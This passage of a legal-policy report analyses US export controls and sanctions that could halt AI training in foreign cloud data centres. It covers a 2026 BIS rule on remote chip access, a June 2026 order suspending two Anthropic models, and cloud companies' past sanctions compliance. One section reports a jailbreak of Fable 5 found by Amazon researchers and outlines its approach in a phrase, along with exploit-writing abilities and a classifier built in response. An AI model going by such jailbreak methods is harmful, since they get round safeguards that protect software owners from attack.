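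The firm also points out that BIS has not clearly settled whether a provider must count separate restricted customers together. If it must, ordinary business could put the provider over the threshold. A hundred small Chinese companies that each rented one eight-chip server would together use 800 H100s, which is enough to cross it, although no single customer could train a leading model.

### Which customers count

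A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country on the Country Group D:5 list. The list contains about two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China. Customer A is restricted even if it is an Irish company with Irish staff, because its ultimate parent is Chinese.

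The rule does not restrict customers B and C, whatever the size of their runs. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that European data centres may keep buying and operating American hardware for ordinary customers. The rule would not help officials worried about the overall pace of AI research, because two of the three Irish runs would continue.

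B and C could still come under the rule through their own customers. According to the rule's preamble, the restriction extends to a data centre whose unrestricted customer is training a model for a restricted company, taking part in such training, or providing models to such a company. If C agreed to train a model for a Chinese carmaker, the data centre would be indirectly supplying computing to the carmaker. The same could happen if B sold a Chinese company access to its finished model, though it is less clear how much of B's computing would then count towards the threshold.

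Section 744.24 applies regardless of the operator's nationality, so an American hyperscaler needs the same licence as a Malaysian data-centre company. A separate provision of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if the supplier reports each month on the chips, their quantity and their destination. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Adding Ireland would give officials a better record of new chips going to the hyperscaler's Irish region, but it would not stop the runs there.

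The new control does not cover data centres in the United States, the National Law Review notes, because an export or an in-country transfer has to involve a foreign country. Section 744.24 would therefore not stop Customer A from moving its run from Dublin to Virginia and renting the same number of chips. The US government might prefer this in an emergency, since the machines would be on American soil.

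### What a supplier has to know

The licence requirement depends on the supplier's "knowledge" of a forbidden use, which under the EAR includes awareness that such a use is highly probable. A chip supplier must collect information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies from a restricted country own or control any of them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, and the supplier can proceed only after resolving the doubt.

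The hyperscaler probably knows from its own records who owns Customer A. A reseller in Singapore that rented thousands of chips and refused to name its clients would be a harder case, and under the presumption the supplier could not rely on the refusal alone. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that BIS seems to expect suppliers to look at control as well as ownership. If a Chinese investor had a minority stake in Customer C but appointed most of its board, the supplier would need to ask more questions.

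BIS also requires a company that supplies these items without a licence to tell the recipient that using them for restricted customers above the threshold would need BIS's permission, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). An operator that later rented the chips to Customer A would find it hard to claim it didn't know about the rule.

These checks give the government information it would need before a shutdown. A provider that tracks the ownership and computing use of its large customers can answer an official's questions about them within hours. But the checks focus on ties to restricted countries, so the records might contain little about the purpose of C's run.

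### Chips already installed and runs already under way

BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as an in-country transfer, because a control on new shipments alone would not affect chips already installed abroad, such as those in the Irish region. If the hyperscaler starts renting 16,000 installed chips to a Chinese-owned company today, BIS regards the change as a transaction that needs a licence, even though the chips have the same owner and stay in the same racks. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in the original export.

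A data centre that was already supplying restricted companies with a "significant" volume of computing before 19 November 2026 has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. The operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it, and BIS reviews applications case by case without promising a quick answer.

Suppose Customer A began a 60-day run on 10 November. It would finish in early January, more than a month before the deadline. If A instead began the run on 10 December as a new customer, the provider would need a licence before assigning it the chips. If A had been a large customer for years and was starting another run, it would be less clear whether the provider needed a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that BIS has not explained how the 90-day period fits with the ban on individual transfers.

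The rule exempts computing for "commercial recommender systems", the tools that online shops and social networks use to rank or suggest products and content. The system must be designed and used only for this purpose, and the supplier must report the customer, the computing power and the checks it performed. A system that generates text, images, software or other new content does not qualify. A's provider might therefore be exempt if A were training a model to suggest shoes, but would not be if A were training a general-purpose language model. Katten warns of an inconsistency, because the preamble suggests that existing operators serving recommender systems must also get a licence after 90 days.

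BIS also asserts in the preamble that the October 2023 control already covered a restricted company that was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, meaning it used more than half of the centre's total computing power. It encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Whether A crossed the 50% line would depend on the meaning of "data centre". A's 16,000 chips would be 16% of a region with 100,000, but 80% of a single building with 20,000. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments "contestable", and many operators had understood the 2023 control differently.

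### Whether the rule could force an immediate stop

The November rule requires a licence but does not order anyone to switch off machines. The stated consequence for an existing operator that fails to get a licence is that it may "face future export restrictions". Losing access to new chips would badly damage a hyperscaler over a few years, so the threat would probably persuade it to drop A by the deadline, but it would not halt a run immediately.

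Earlier in the year, BIS had also chosen not to interrupt working data centres. In guidance of May 2026, it reminded suppliers that chips for companies with Chinese headquarters still needed licences. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* reports that in the same guidance BIS told bona fide data centre operators they did not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing the advanced computing items they had. But BIS gave this assurance only until further notice.

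The activities in the guidance resemble those in General Prohibition Ten, an older and much broader part of the EAR. It forbids anyone to use, store, service or otherwise deal in an item while knowing that an export violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. If a supplier had sent A's chips to Dublin in breach of the 2023 control, continuing to run them could itself be a violation. BIS could put an operator at immediate legal risk by withdrawing its assurance, without publishing a new rule. It would still have to show that an export violation had occurred or was about to occur, which would be difficult for chips that the hyperscaler bought for general use.

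BIS has applied the prohibition to machines abroad before. In March 2022 it published a list of about 100 aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia in breach of new export controls, and warned that anyone who refuelled or repaired them might break US law. Companies outside Russia had good reason to obey, but Russian airlines could keep flying many of the aircraft at home. A company that controls a cloud region in Ireland is more like the companies outside Russia, because it has a great deal to lose in the United States.

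BIS could act faster against A by letter. Section 744.24 includes its own "is informed" power, which lets BIS tell a company that specified items now require a licence because they present an unacceptable risk of ending up in the restricted use. Officials could write to the hyperscaler and make the requirement effective the same day. BIS might argue that such a letter overrides the 90-day period, which the provider would dispute.

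The provider could also argue that a letter does not apply to a run in progress, because BIS may require a licence for an export, re-export or transfer, and A's chips are not changing hands or use. BIS has a partial answer, because large training runs need replacement chips. When one of A's chips fails and the control plane assigns a spare from the general pool, the spare changes from a permitted use to a restricted one, which on BIS's reading is a new transfer. A letter could therefore prevent the provider from replacing A's failed chips, and a run on 16,000 chips would soon have to shrink or stop. But officials could not choose the exact hour, as they could with an order to shut the machines down.

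The legal uncertainty gives the hyperscaler grounds for a lawsuit, but it would probably stop A's run without testing these arguments in court. Nvidia and the software companies obeyed their letters at once, and a cloud provider that depends on a steady supply of American chips has little reason to risk a criminal investigation for one customer.

After February 2027, the licence could become the government's best tool. If BIS licenses the hyperscaler to keep serving A, it can attach conditions to the licence, and under the EAR it can revise, suspend or revoke the licence without notice. It could require the provider to report the size of each run, keep a current list of A's machines and halt them within an hour of an official request. A provider that accepted those terms would not need to debate the meaning of "transfer" during an emergency.

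No such licence exists for Customer C, and a letter under section 744.24 would not fit its case because that power concerns computing for restricted companies. BIS could issue a new interim final rule with a wider scope, and ECRA does not require it to consult the public first, but it would still have to identify a transfer in a run already under way. IEEPA's power to prohibit a service is the more natural choice for C.

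Even for A, halting the computation would leave the checkpoint intact. The AI Diffusion Rule contained a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, but BIS removed it in November 2026 along with the rest of that scheme. Section 744.24 restricts the supply of computing power, so it does not by itself prevent A from copying its files to another country and resuming the run there. American-designed chips in the new data centre would be subject to the same licence requirement, but an operator with no American business might ignore it, and the rule might not cover a supplier of Chinese-designed chips.

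### Whether BIS exceeded its authority

A provider that challenged BIS could argue that Congress gave the agency power over items, not computing services. BIS's own record supports this argument. It advised for almost 18 years that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and then asked Congress for a law on remote access. WilmerHale notes that Congress has described the bill as an expansion of the authority in ECRA, which suggests that ECRA does not already cover remote access. After the Tornado Cash ruling against OFAC, BIS could not expect a court to defer to its new reading.

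The challenger can also argue from ECRA's wording that Congress knew how to write a power over services and chose to limit it. Besides the movement of items, the act lets the government control US persons' activities abroad, but only in listed fields such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence. Training an ordinary commercial model is not on that list.

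BIS answers that it still regulates chips. It calls the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls, and the licence requirement in section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers of hardware. Export officials have long asked what a buyer will do with a product and refused permission for some uses. Renting the product to a company that could not lawfully buy it is one such use. Wiley Rein supports this answer in part, since it reads the rule as narrowing the old position on cloud services but not completely overturning it. Providers may still freely rent out computing that does not use the controlled chips.

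This defence is convincing for new chips. If Nvidia knows that a server in Dublin will go straight to a Chinese-owned customer, BIS can control the shipment without claiming any power over the cloud service. The defence is weaker for an operator that bought its chips years ago and merely signs a new customer. BIS can call this a change of end use, but the change is in who benefits from the service. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) concludes that the United States now requires licences based on services that companies provide using items.

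The weakest part may be the demand that existing operators get a licence within 90 days. These operators have shipped nothing and may not have changed how they use their chips. WilmerHale finds that BIS has not identified which prohibition the licence would exempt them from. A court could strike down this demand and leave the controls on new hardware in place. If Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, BIS could reissue the demand on a stronger legal basis.

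A challenger would first face a procedural obstacle, because ECRA exempts most BIS decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which TikTok used successfully against the Commerce Department in 2020. The provider would have to show that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers or had violated the Constitution, not just that it had ignored milder options. Otherwise, it would have to disobey and raise the point in its defence when the government sought a penalty. Customer A could also try to sue, but it might first have to persuade a judge that it could challenge a licence requirement that binds its provider.

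## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026, five months before BIS issued its rule on rented chips, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to the AI developer Anthropic. He told the company that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening, and most users did not get them back until 1 July. This is the nearest precedent for a sudden suspension order, because a company stopped a running service worldwide within hours, without a court hearing or a published rule. But Lutnick's order concerned the use of finished models, and he sent it to their developer, so it is a better guide to what might happen to some of the Irish customers than to others.

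### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to selected organisations that use it to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the jailbreak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June. Senior officials met at the White House the next morning.

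Accounts of the following hours conflict, especially over how long Anthropic had to comply. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes, and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) gives nearly the same figure. That figure seems to come from people close to the company. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), one of them says the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday and demanded that both models be down in 90 minutes. If so, the deadline expired at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before Anthropic had a written order.

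Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its announcement that night, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), states that the order "took effect immediately", and neither document mentions 90 minutes. The 90 minutes therefore appear to belong to the earlier telephone demand, while the letter allowed no time. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., some four hours and forty minutes after the letter arrived and nine hours after the reported call.

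A senior White House official described the afternoon differently in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), calling the controls a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined three calls, asked for more time and information, and made no commitment to withdraw the models. A person close to Anthropic replied that officials had never begged or even asked, and had just set a deadline. Both sources were anonymous and had an interest in how the day was portrayed, but in both accounts officials pressed Anthropic by phone before they sent the letter.

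The order was in writing. Reuters saw a copy on 15 June, according to its report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), and Bloomberg published the letter the next day. In it, Lutnick threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply.

### Why everyone lost access

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available abroad or to a foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. For foreign nationals inside the United States, he relied on the concept of a deemed export, under which the EAR treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's country. He did not tell Anthropic to shut the models down, and American citizens and permanent residents in the United States could lawfully have kept using both.

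To separate them from everyone else, Anthropic would have had to know each user's citizenship. The company already blocked users in adversary countries, but a network address shows only roughly where a computer is, so it cannot distinguish a Canadian from an American in the same Boston office. A business customer may also build an app on the model and pass on requests from thousands of people who have no direct contact with Anthropic. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An imperfect filter would have been risky because a company can owe civil penalties under the EAR even for unintentional violations.

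Two weeks later, the government relaxed the nationality test, which made a narrower restriction workable. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, and exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect citizenship data, which might let it comply more selectively with a similar order in future.

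A cloud provider would have an easier task in the Irish case, because it knows which companies its three customers are and can stop one customer's machines without affecting another's. Officials could avoid the problems of the June order by naming the customer, or by defining a group of customers by where they are headquartered, as BIS did in November. If they barred foreign nationals from using the machines, they might also stop Customer B, because an American AI developer is likely to employ foreign engineers.

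### What officials feared and how Anthropic answered

Anthropic had itself warned that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without safeguards. These models can find previously unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Officials feared that the jailbreak would give this ability to anyone who could open a Fable account. A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had proof. According to Axios, at least five other companies also contacted the administration.

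David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, argued that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety when it declined to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Another official gave a more practical reason in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Officials might give a similar reason for halting training runs in an emergency about the pace of AI research.

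Anthropic disputed both the evidence and the remedy. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company also thought perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any developer, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost every new release.

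Anthropic later tested the findings in Amazon's report on other models. It found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end.

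The public evidence supports Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak revealed little, although the company ran the tests itself and the government did not publish its own analysis. But most of that evidence appeared after the shutdown. On Friday afternoon, officials had a warning from one of the world's largest cloud companies and the developer's claim that the warning was mistaken. They would probably face the same problem in an emergency about AI research, because the developers best able to judge the warning would also have the most to lose from a halt.

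Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted them to do so under a statute with a transparent and fair process. Lutnick instead used a letter that did not explain the specific danger or what Anthropic had to do to end the restriction.

### The two provisions in the letter

Lutnick cited two sources of authority. The first, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, is another "is informed" power. It covers items at unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users or purposes in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

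The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of ECRA. It authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

The military-intelligence provision concerns a set of named countries, whereas Lutnick's order restricted every foreign national, including Canadians and Irish people. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for that. Fable and Mythos might well interest Chinese or Russian intelligence agencies, though, and the firm accepts that public reports of the models' abilities gave officials a factual basis for that worry.

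The difficulty with the ECRA provision is procedural, because in the same section Congress called for an interagency process, with public notice and comment, to identify the technologies that need control. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one. The government can argue that Congress allowed interim controls because some threats cannot wait for a long process. A challenger would answer that an interim control still has to concern a technology that the government has properly identified.

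### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Both provisions also require an export, a re-export or a transfer. When someone in Toronto uses Fable, the prompt goes to a data centre, the model runs there, and the user receives the answer but never the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things the government might claim Anthropic was exporting: the weights, the answers or the access itself.

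The weights are the easiest to treat as technology under the EAR, but a control on them would affect very few people because it would cover foreign employees who handle the weights, not customers who send prompts.

The government has a stronger case with the models' answers, because the user plainly receives them. The EAR's definition of technology includes information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the models as a whole, and most of their answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks. Rozenshtein concludes that the government would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

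Access is the broadest of the three and the hardest to fit into the regulations. BIS had long held that using remote cloud software, like renting computing power, was not an export. For users inside the United States, the government would also have to show a "release" of technology. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

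The government's best reply would be that access gradually gives the technology away through distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is weak, comparing it to the EAR's treatment of ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled person can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, yet the deemed-export rule covers only source code. If sharing object code does not count as a release even though someone could laboriously extract the source code, it is hard to see why giving access to a model should count as one because someone could distill it.

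Lawyers differed on how serious these problems were. Rozenshtein thought the framework was at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the First Amendment, since courts have treated published code as protected speech. In Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a leading AI model is exactly the sort of technology, with both civilian and military uses, that they exist to govern.

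That argument is persuasive about what Congress might want to control, but it does not explain why answering a prompt counts as exporting the model. BIS did not need to treat answers as exports in its November rule, because it applied the licence requirement to moving the chips or changing their use.

### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds software for litigators, did. It filed *Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States* in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion was using Fable to develop its product, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion claimed that each day without the model caused it irreparable harm because its competitors kept making progress.

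Legion asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and that no existing export classification covered access to an AI model in the cloud. It also invoked IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, but Lutnick had acted under ECRA, which does not contain that exemption.

As a customer, Legion also had to trace its loss to the government. TechRadar quotes Legion's claim that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had only obeyed a command backed by penalties. Customer C would have to make the same argument if it challenged an order addressed to its cloud provider.

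The court never ruled on any of this. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion voluntarily dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). Even if the court had moved as fast as in TikTok's 2020 case, where the first injunction came nine days after filing, Legion would have had a decision on 2 July, a day after Fable returned.

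### How ECRA limits court review

Legion would have had a harder time in court than TikTok did, because ECRA exempts most BIS decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act. A judge could not cancel the June order merely because the jailbreak was minor or a narrower restriction would have been enough.

Unless it brought a constitutional claim, such as one about free speech, Legion would have had to show that BIS acted outside its powers, which is hard to prove in court. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected such a challenge from the delivery company FedEx, which had argued that BIS could not penalise it for carrying a forbidden parcel without showing that FedEx knew about the violation. The court held that FedEx had to show that BIS had clearly violated the statute, not just that the agency's interpretation was debatable.

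That standard gives BIS more discretion than OFAC has under IEEPA. A judge might think BIS had misread "export" and still leave the order in force because the reading was not plainly impossible. Legion's stronger argument was probably that Lutnick had used a provision about military intelligence in named countries to restrict people from every country. Even against that argument, the government could have relied instead on ECRA's broader power over emerging technologies.

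### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic complied with the order but publicly disagreed with it. Its senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. According to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday but resumed later in the week.

The company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It reported that the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

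On 26 June Lutnick approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic promised, among other things, to give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to set aside computing power for government research.

Negotiation was faster than a lawsuit would have been, but it left the legal questions unresolved. Anthropic had already sued the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, and Huamani reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that a federal judge ruled in the company's favour in August. But in the export control dispute, Anthropic had a commercial reason to settle quickly, because its two most powerful products were offline while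 its competitors kept selling theirs.

### What a cloud provider could expect

A hyperscaler would probably obey a similar letter just as quickly. The June events also give a rough idea of how long officials need. Lutnick sent his letter about a day after Amazon warned Bessent, and the models were offline less than five hours later. Most of the delay came from officials deciding what to do and arguing with the developer.

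The technical part of that timetable is a poor guide to how long it would take to stop a training run. Anthropic could stop serving a finished model by refusing new requests, and restore it later without losing any work. A provider that stops a training run has to find the customer's machines and decide what to do with the latest checkpoint. The June order concerned who could use the models and did not require Anthropic to stop training anything.

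The legal theory behind the June order also fits cloud providers poorly. The government claimed that Anthropic was releasing its own technology to users, whereas a cloud provider rents out chips and the customer brings the model. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code, not chips, so an order to the provider would need a different basis, such as the November rule for Customer A or IEEPA for Customer C. Customer C's weights are also probably outside the EAR, because a European company is producing them in Ireland. To control them under the EAR, BIS would first have to make a rule that models trained on American-designed chips count as foreign products subject to US jurisdiction.

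Customer B is the best match for the precedent. IEEPA is hard to use against an American company with no foreign interest in its contract, but an "is informed" letter needs no such interest. Officials could write to B and require a licence before it sent weights or code from the United States to the Irish region, or gave foreign engineers access to them. Weights fit the EAR better than any other part of a model, so B would have a weaker defence than Anthropic had. It is unclear whether the letter would stop a run whose code and latest checkpoint were already in Dublin. But B could no longer send corrected code there when something broke, and any foreign engineers who handled the weights would have to stop work.

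The June order also affected cloud companies, although Lutnick had written only to Anthropic. Anthropic sells its models through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as well as its own website. When it announced Fable's return, it promised to re-enable access on those three platforms as quickly as possible, so customers there had lost the model too. When a developer controls a workload and is willing to obey, the government may not need to involve the cloud provider.

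Officials may not need a letter either. A few weeks before the June order, the government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic complied quickly. HSF Kramer and Mayer Brown report that, after the order, OpenAI limited the first release of its next model to a small group of partners at the government's request. A hyperscaler that had watched Anthropic lose its best products for 18 days might suspend Customer A after a telephone call, which would leave A with no written order to challenge in court.

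## How cloud providers have carried out sanctions

No large cloud provider is publicly known to have received an order to halt a customer's training run. But cloud and software companies have applied sanctions for years, which involves much of what a suspension order would require: finding the customer, deciding whether the rule covers them, and closing the account.

OFAC usually gives these instructions in public, through published lists and general rules. The Harvard Law Review essay on Fable notes that OFAC has no direct equivalent of BIS's "is informed" letters. A customer can therefore learn of a measure at the same time as its provider and may have time to move its checkpoint.

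### From a sanctions list to a closed account

OFAC's main tool is the list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN list), which names people and organisations whose property US persons must block. A provider's software compares the list with customers' names, addresses and tax numbers, and staff examine the possible matches. The provider needs to check customers when they sign up and again whenever OFAC changes the list. The repeat check matters more for a suspension order, because the target already has an account.

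Some sanctions cover whole territories, such as Crimea and North Korea, so providers also have to work out where their customers are. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, does this using internet addresses, payment history and other sources, but not nationality. A programmer who travels to a sanctioned region may lose some services until they leave.

Ownership takes longer to check. Under OFAC's 50 per cent rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons own at least half of it, directly or indirectly, even if its name is not on the list. For example, OFAC (2023) applies this rule to companies owned by Venezuela's government. OFAC adds together the stakes of different blocked owners. If it listed two investors who held 30% and 25% of Customer C, the European company, C would be blocked because their combined stake is 55%. If it listed only the Chinese parent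 of Customer A, A would be blocked too.

Once staff confirm a match, the provider suspends the account and keeps the customer's property where it is. GitHub blocks listed users from all its features. For some categories of sanctions, it believes the law bars it from letting users download or even delete their private code without government permission. A cloud provider that took the same view would deny A access to A's checkpoint even without a separate instruction.

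OFAC can ease sanctions by issuing licences. A general licence allows a type of transaction for everyone who meets its terms, while a specific licence covers a particular applicant. OFAC often issues a general licence for winding down, which gives companies a few weeks or months to end their dealings. After President Obama banned most trade with Crimea on 19 December 2014, companies had just over six weeks, until 1 February 2015, to wind down.

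These licences can have conditions that are easy to miss. According to OFAC (2020), companies that used the Crimea licence had to report their transactions within ten days of finishing them. Amazon reported 245 on time and another 362 long after the deadline. Because Amazon reported those 362 late, the licence no longer covered them, and they became apparent violations.

### Why companies cut off more than the law requires

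Most US sanctions carry strict civil liability, so a company can owe a penalty even if it did not know it was dealing with a sanctioned customer. Not knowing may reduce the penalty.

The maximum penalties for sanctions violations can far exceed the value of the business involved. In July 2020, Amazon settled with OFAC over apparent violations involving about $269,000 worth of mostly low-value retail orders. The legal maximum was more than $1.038 billion, nearly 4,000 times as much, because the law sets a high maximum for each violation and there were a great many orders. Amazon paid $134,523, but a compliance officer deciding whether to keep a doubtful customer cannot count on such leniency.

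A provider usually loses much less by closing a lawful customer's account than by serving a sanctioned customer. It loses the subscription and may get bad publicity, but IEEPA protects it from liability in American courts for what it does in good faith to comply with sanctions. It therefore has good reason to suspend questionable accounts before investigating them.

Each Irish customer is very large, paying the hyperscaler about $768,000 a day, so the provider would have a strong reason to check carefully that it was not cutting off the wrong one. But if a government order named the customer, the provider would have little reason to wait, because continuing to serve that customer would probably be a wilful violation and therefore a crime.

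### Adobe in Venezuela

On 5 August 2019 President Trump blocked the property of Venezuela's government but did not ban trade with the whole population. Jones Day's *President Trump Expands Sanctions Targeting Maduro Regime* (2019) quotes OFAC's guidance that "the Venezuelan people are not subject to comprehensive U.S. sanctions". OFAC also issued 13 new general licences and amended 12 others.

Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, nevertheless announced in October that it would deactivate every account in Venezuela. The blog post *Adobe to Ban Users From Venezuela* reproduces its notice, which gave customers until 28 October to download their files. Adobe also claimed the order prevented it from paying refunds, but later promised them.

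Adobe had some reason to be cautious. Trump's order covered anyone who had acted directly or indirectly on behalf of the Venezuelan government, and Adobe could not easily tell a private designer from one working for a ministry. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration Imposes Broad Sanctions on the Government of Venezuela* warned that companies could face sanctions for giving the government "material support". But closing every account went well beyond what OFAC's guidance required.

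The government then gave Adobe a licence to continue, as Engadget (2019) reported on 29 October. Adobe promised to restore lost access within a week and gave paying subscribers 90 days of free service. It also told customers that enterprise licences were not affected.

Adobe planned to cut off customers 84 days after the order and invited them to download their files first. This was considerate to designers who had done nothing wrong, but similar notice to a customer training an AI model would defeat a suspension order, because the customer would copy its checkpoint and could resume training elsewhere.

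### GitHub in Iran, Syria and Crimea

GitHub gave its users much less warning. In July 2019 it restricted private code repositories and paid accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea. *U.S. Sanctions Impact on the Git Community*, by Investigating Archiving Git, describes the case of Shahin Sorkh, a student and software developer who had written about being a programmer in Iran. Readers of a popular technology forum were sharing his post, which GitHub hosted, on 20 July. It disappeared on 25 July, when the restrictions took effect.

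Three days later GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, confirmed the policy. GeekWire's *Microsoft-owned GitHub restricts accounts* quotes his claim that the company had done "no more than what is required by the law". GitHub kept public code available everywhere and let users appeal if they thought it had flagged them by mistake. This restriction was narrower than Adobe's and shows that a provider can stop some of a customer's services while leaving others running.

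The Crimea restrictions had been in force for more than four and a half years when GitHub imposed its block in July 2019. The speed of the block therefore shows how fast GitHub could carry out its own decision, not how fast it responded to the government.

GitHub's restrictions in Iran lasted more than 17 months. On 5 January 2021, GitHub announced in *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) that it had an OFAC licence to offer Iranian developers all its services, including paid ones. IANS's *GitHub to operate in Iran after green signal from US* (2021) quotes Friedman as saying that the company had spent two years making its case. Adobe, by contrast, had its licence within three months of Trump's order.

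### Russian customers after 2022

The big cloud companies withdrew from Russia in stages after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Microsoft suspended new sales there in March, and AWS and Google Cloud stopped accepting new Russian customers the same month. They did not cut off all their existing customers, so many Russian companies kept using American cloud services for another two years.

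European rules ended part of that business first. In December 2023 the EU banned the supply of certain business and industrial design software to Russian companies, with a wind-down period until 20 March 2024. Russian customers of Microsoft and Amazon then received notice that they would lose cloud products in March.

The United States followed on 12 June 2024 with a measure that OFAC calls a determination. In OFAC's *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024), the agency prohibited US persons from supplying anyone located in Russia with:

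- IT consultancy and design services;
- IT support and cloud-based services for software used to manage businesses or to design and manufacture products.

The ban therefore did not cover every cloud workload. It stopped Russian companies from using American cloud services to run their accounts or design machine parts. OFAC said it aimed to disrupt the Russian defence industry's reliance on Western IT systems. The determination also excluded services to companies in Russia that US persons owned or controlled, and services for certain software that the Commerce Department allowed.

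The determination took effect on 12 September, 92 days after OFAC signed it. Cleary Trade Watch's *U.S., UK and EU Sanctions Alignment* (2024) notes that BIS introduced matching export controls on software four days later. The government chose the 92-day delay, which gave companies time to move their accounts and production records to other systems. OFAC could announce a ban without waiting for the Federal Register, since it posted the determination online on the day it was issued and published it in the Federal Register only on 18 July.

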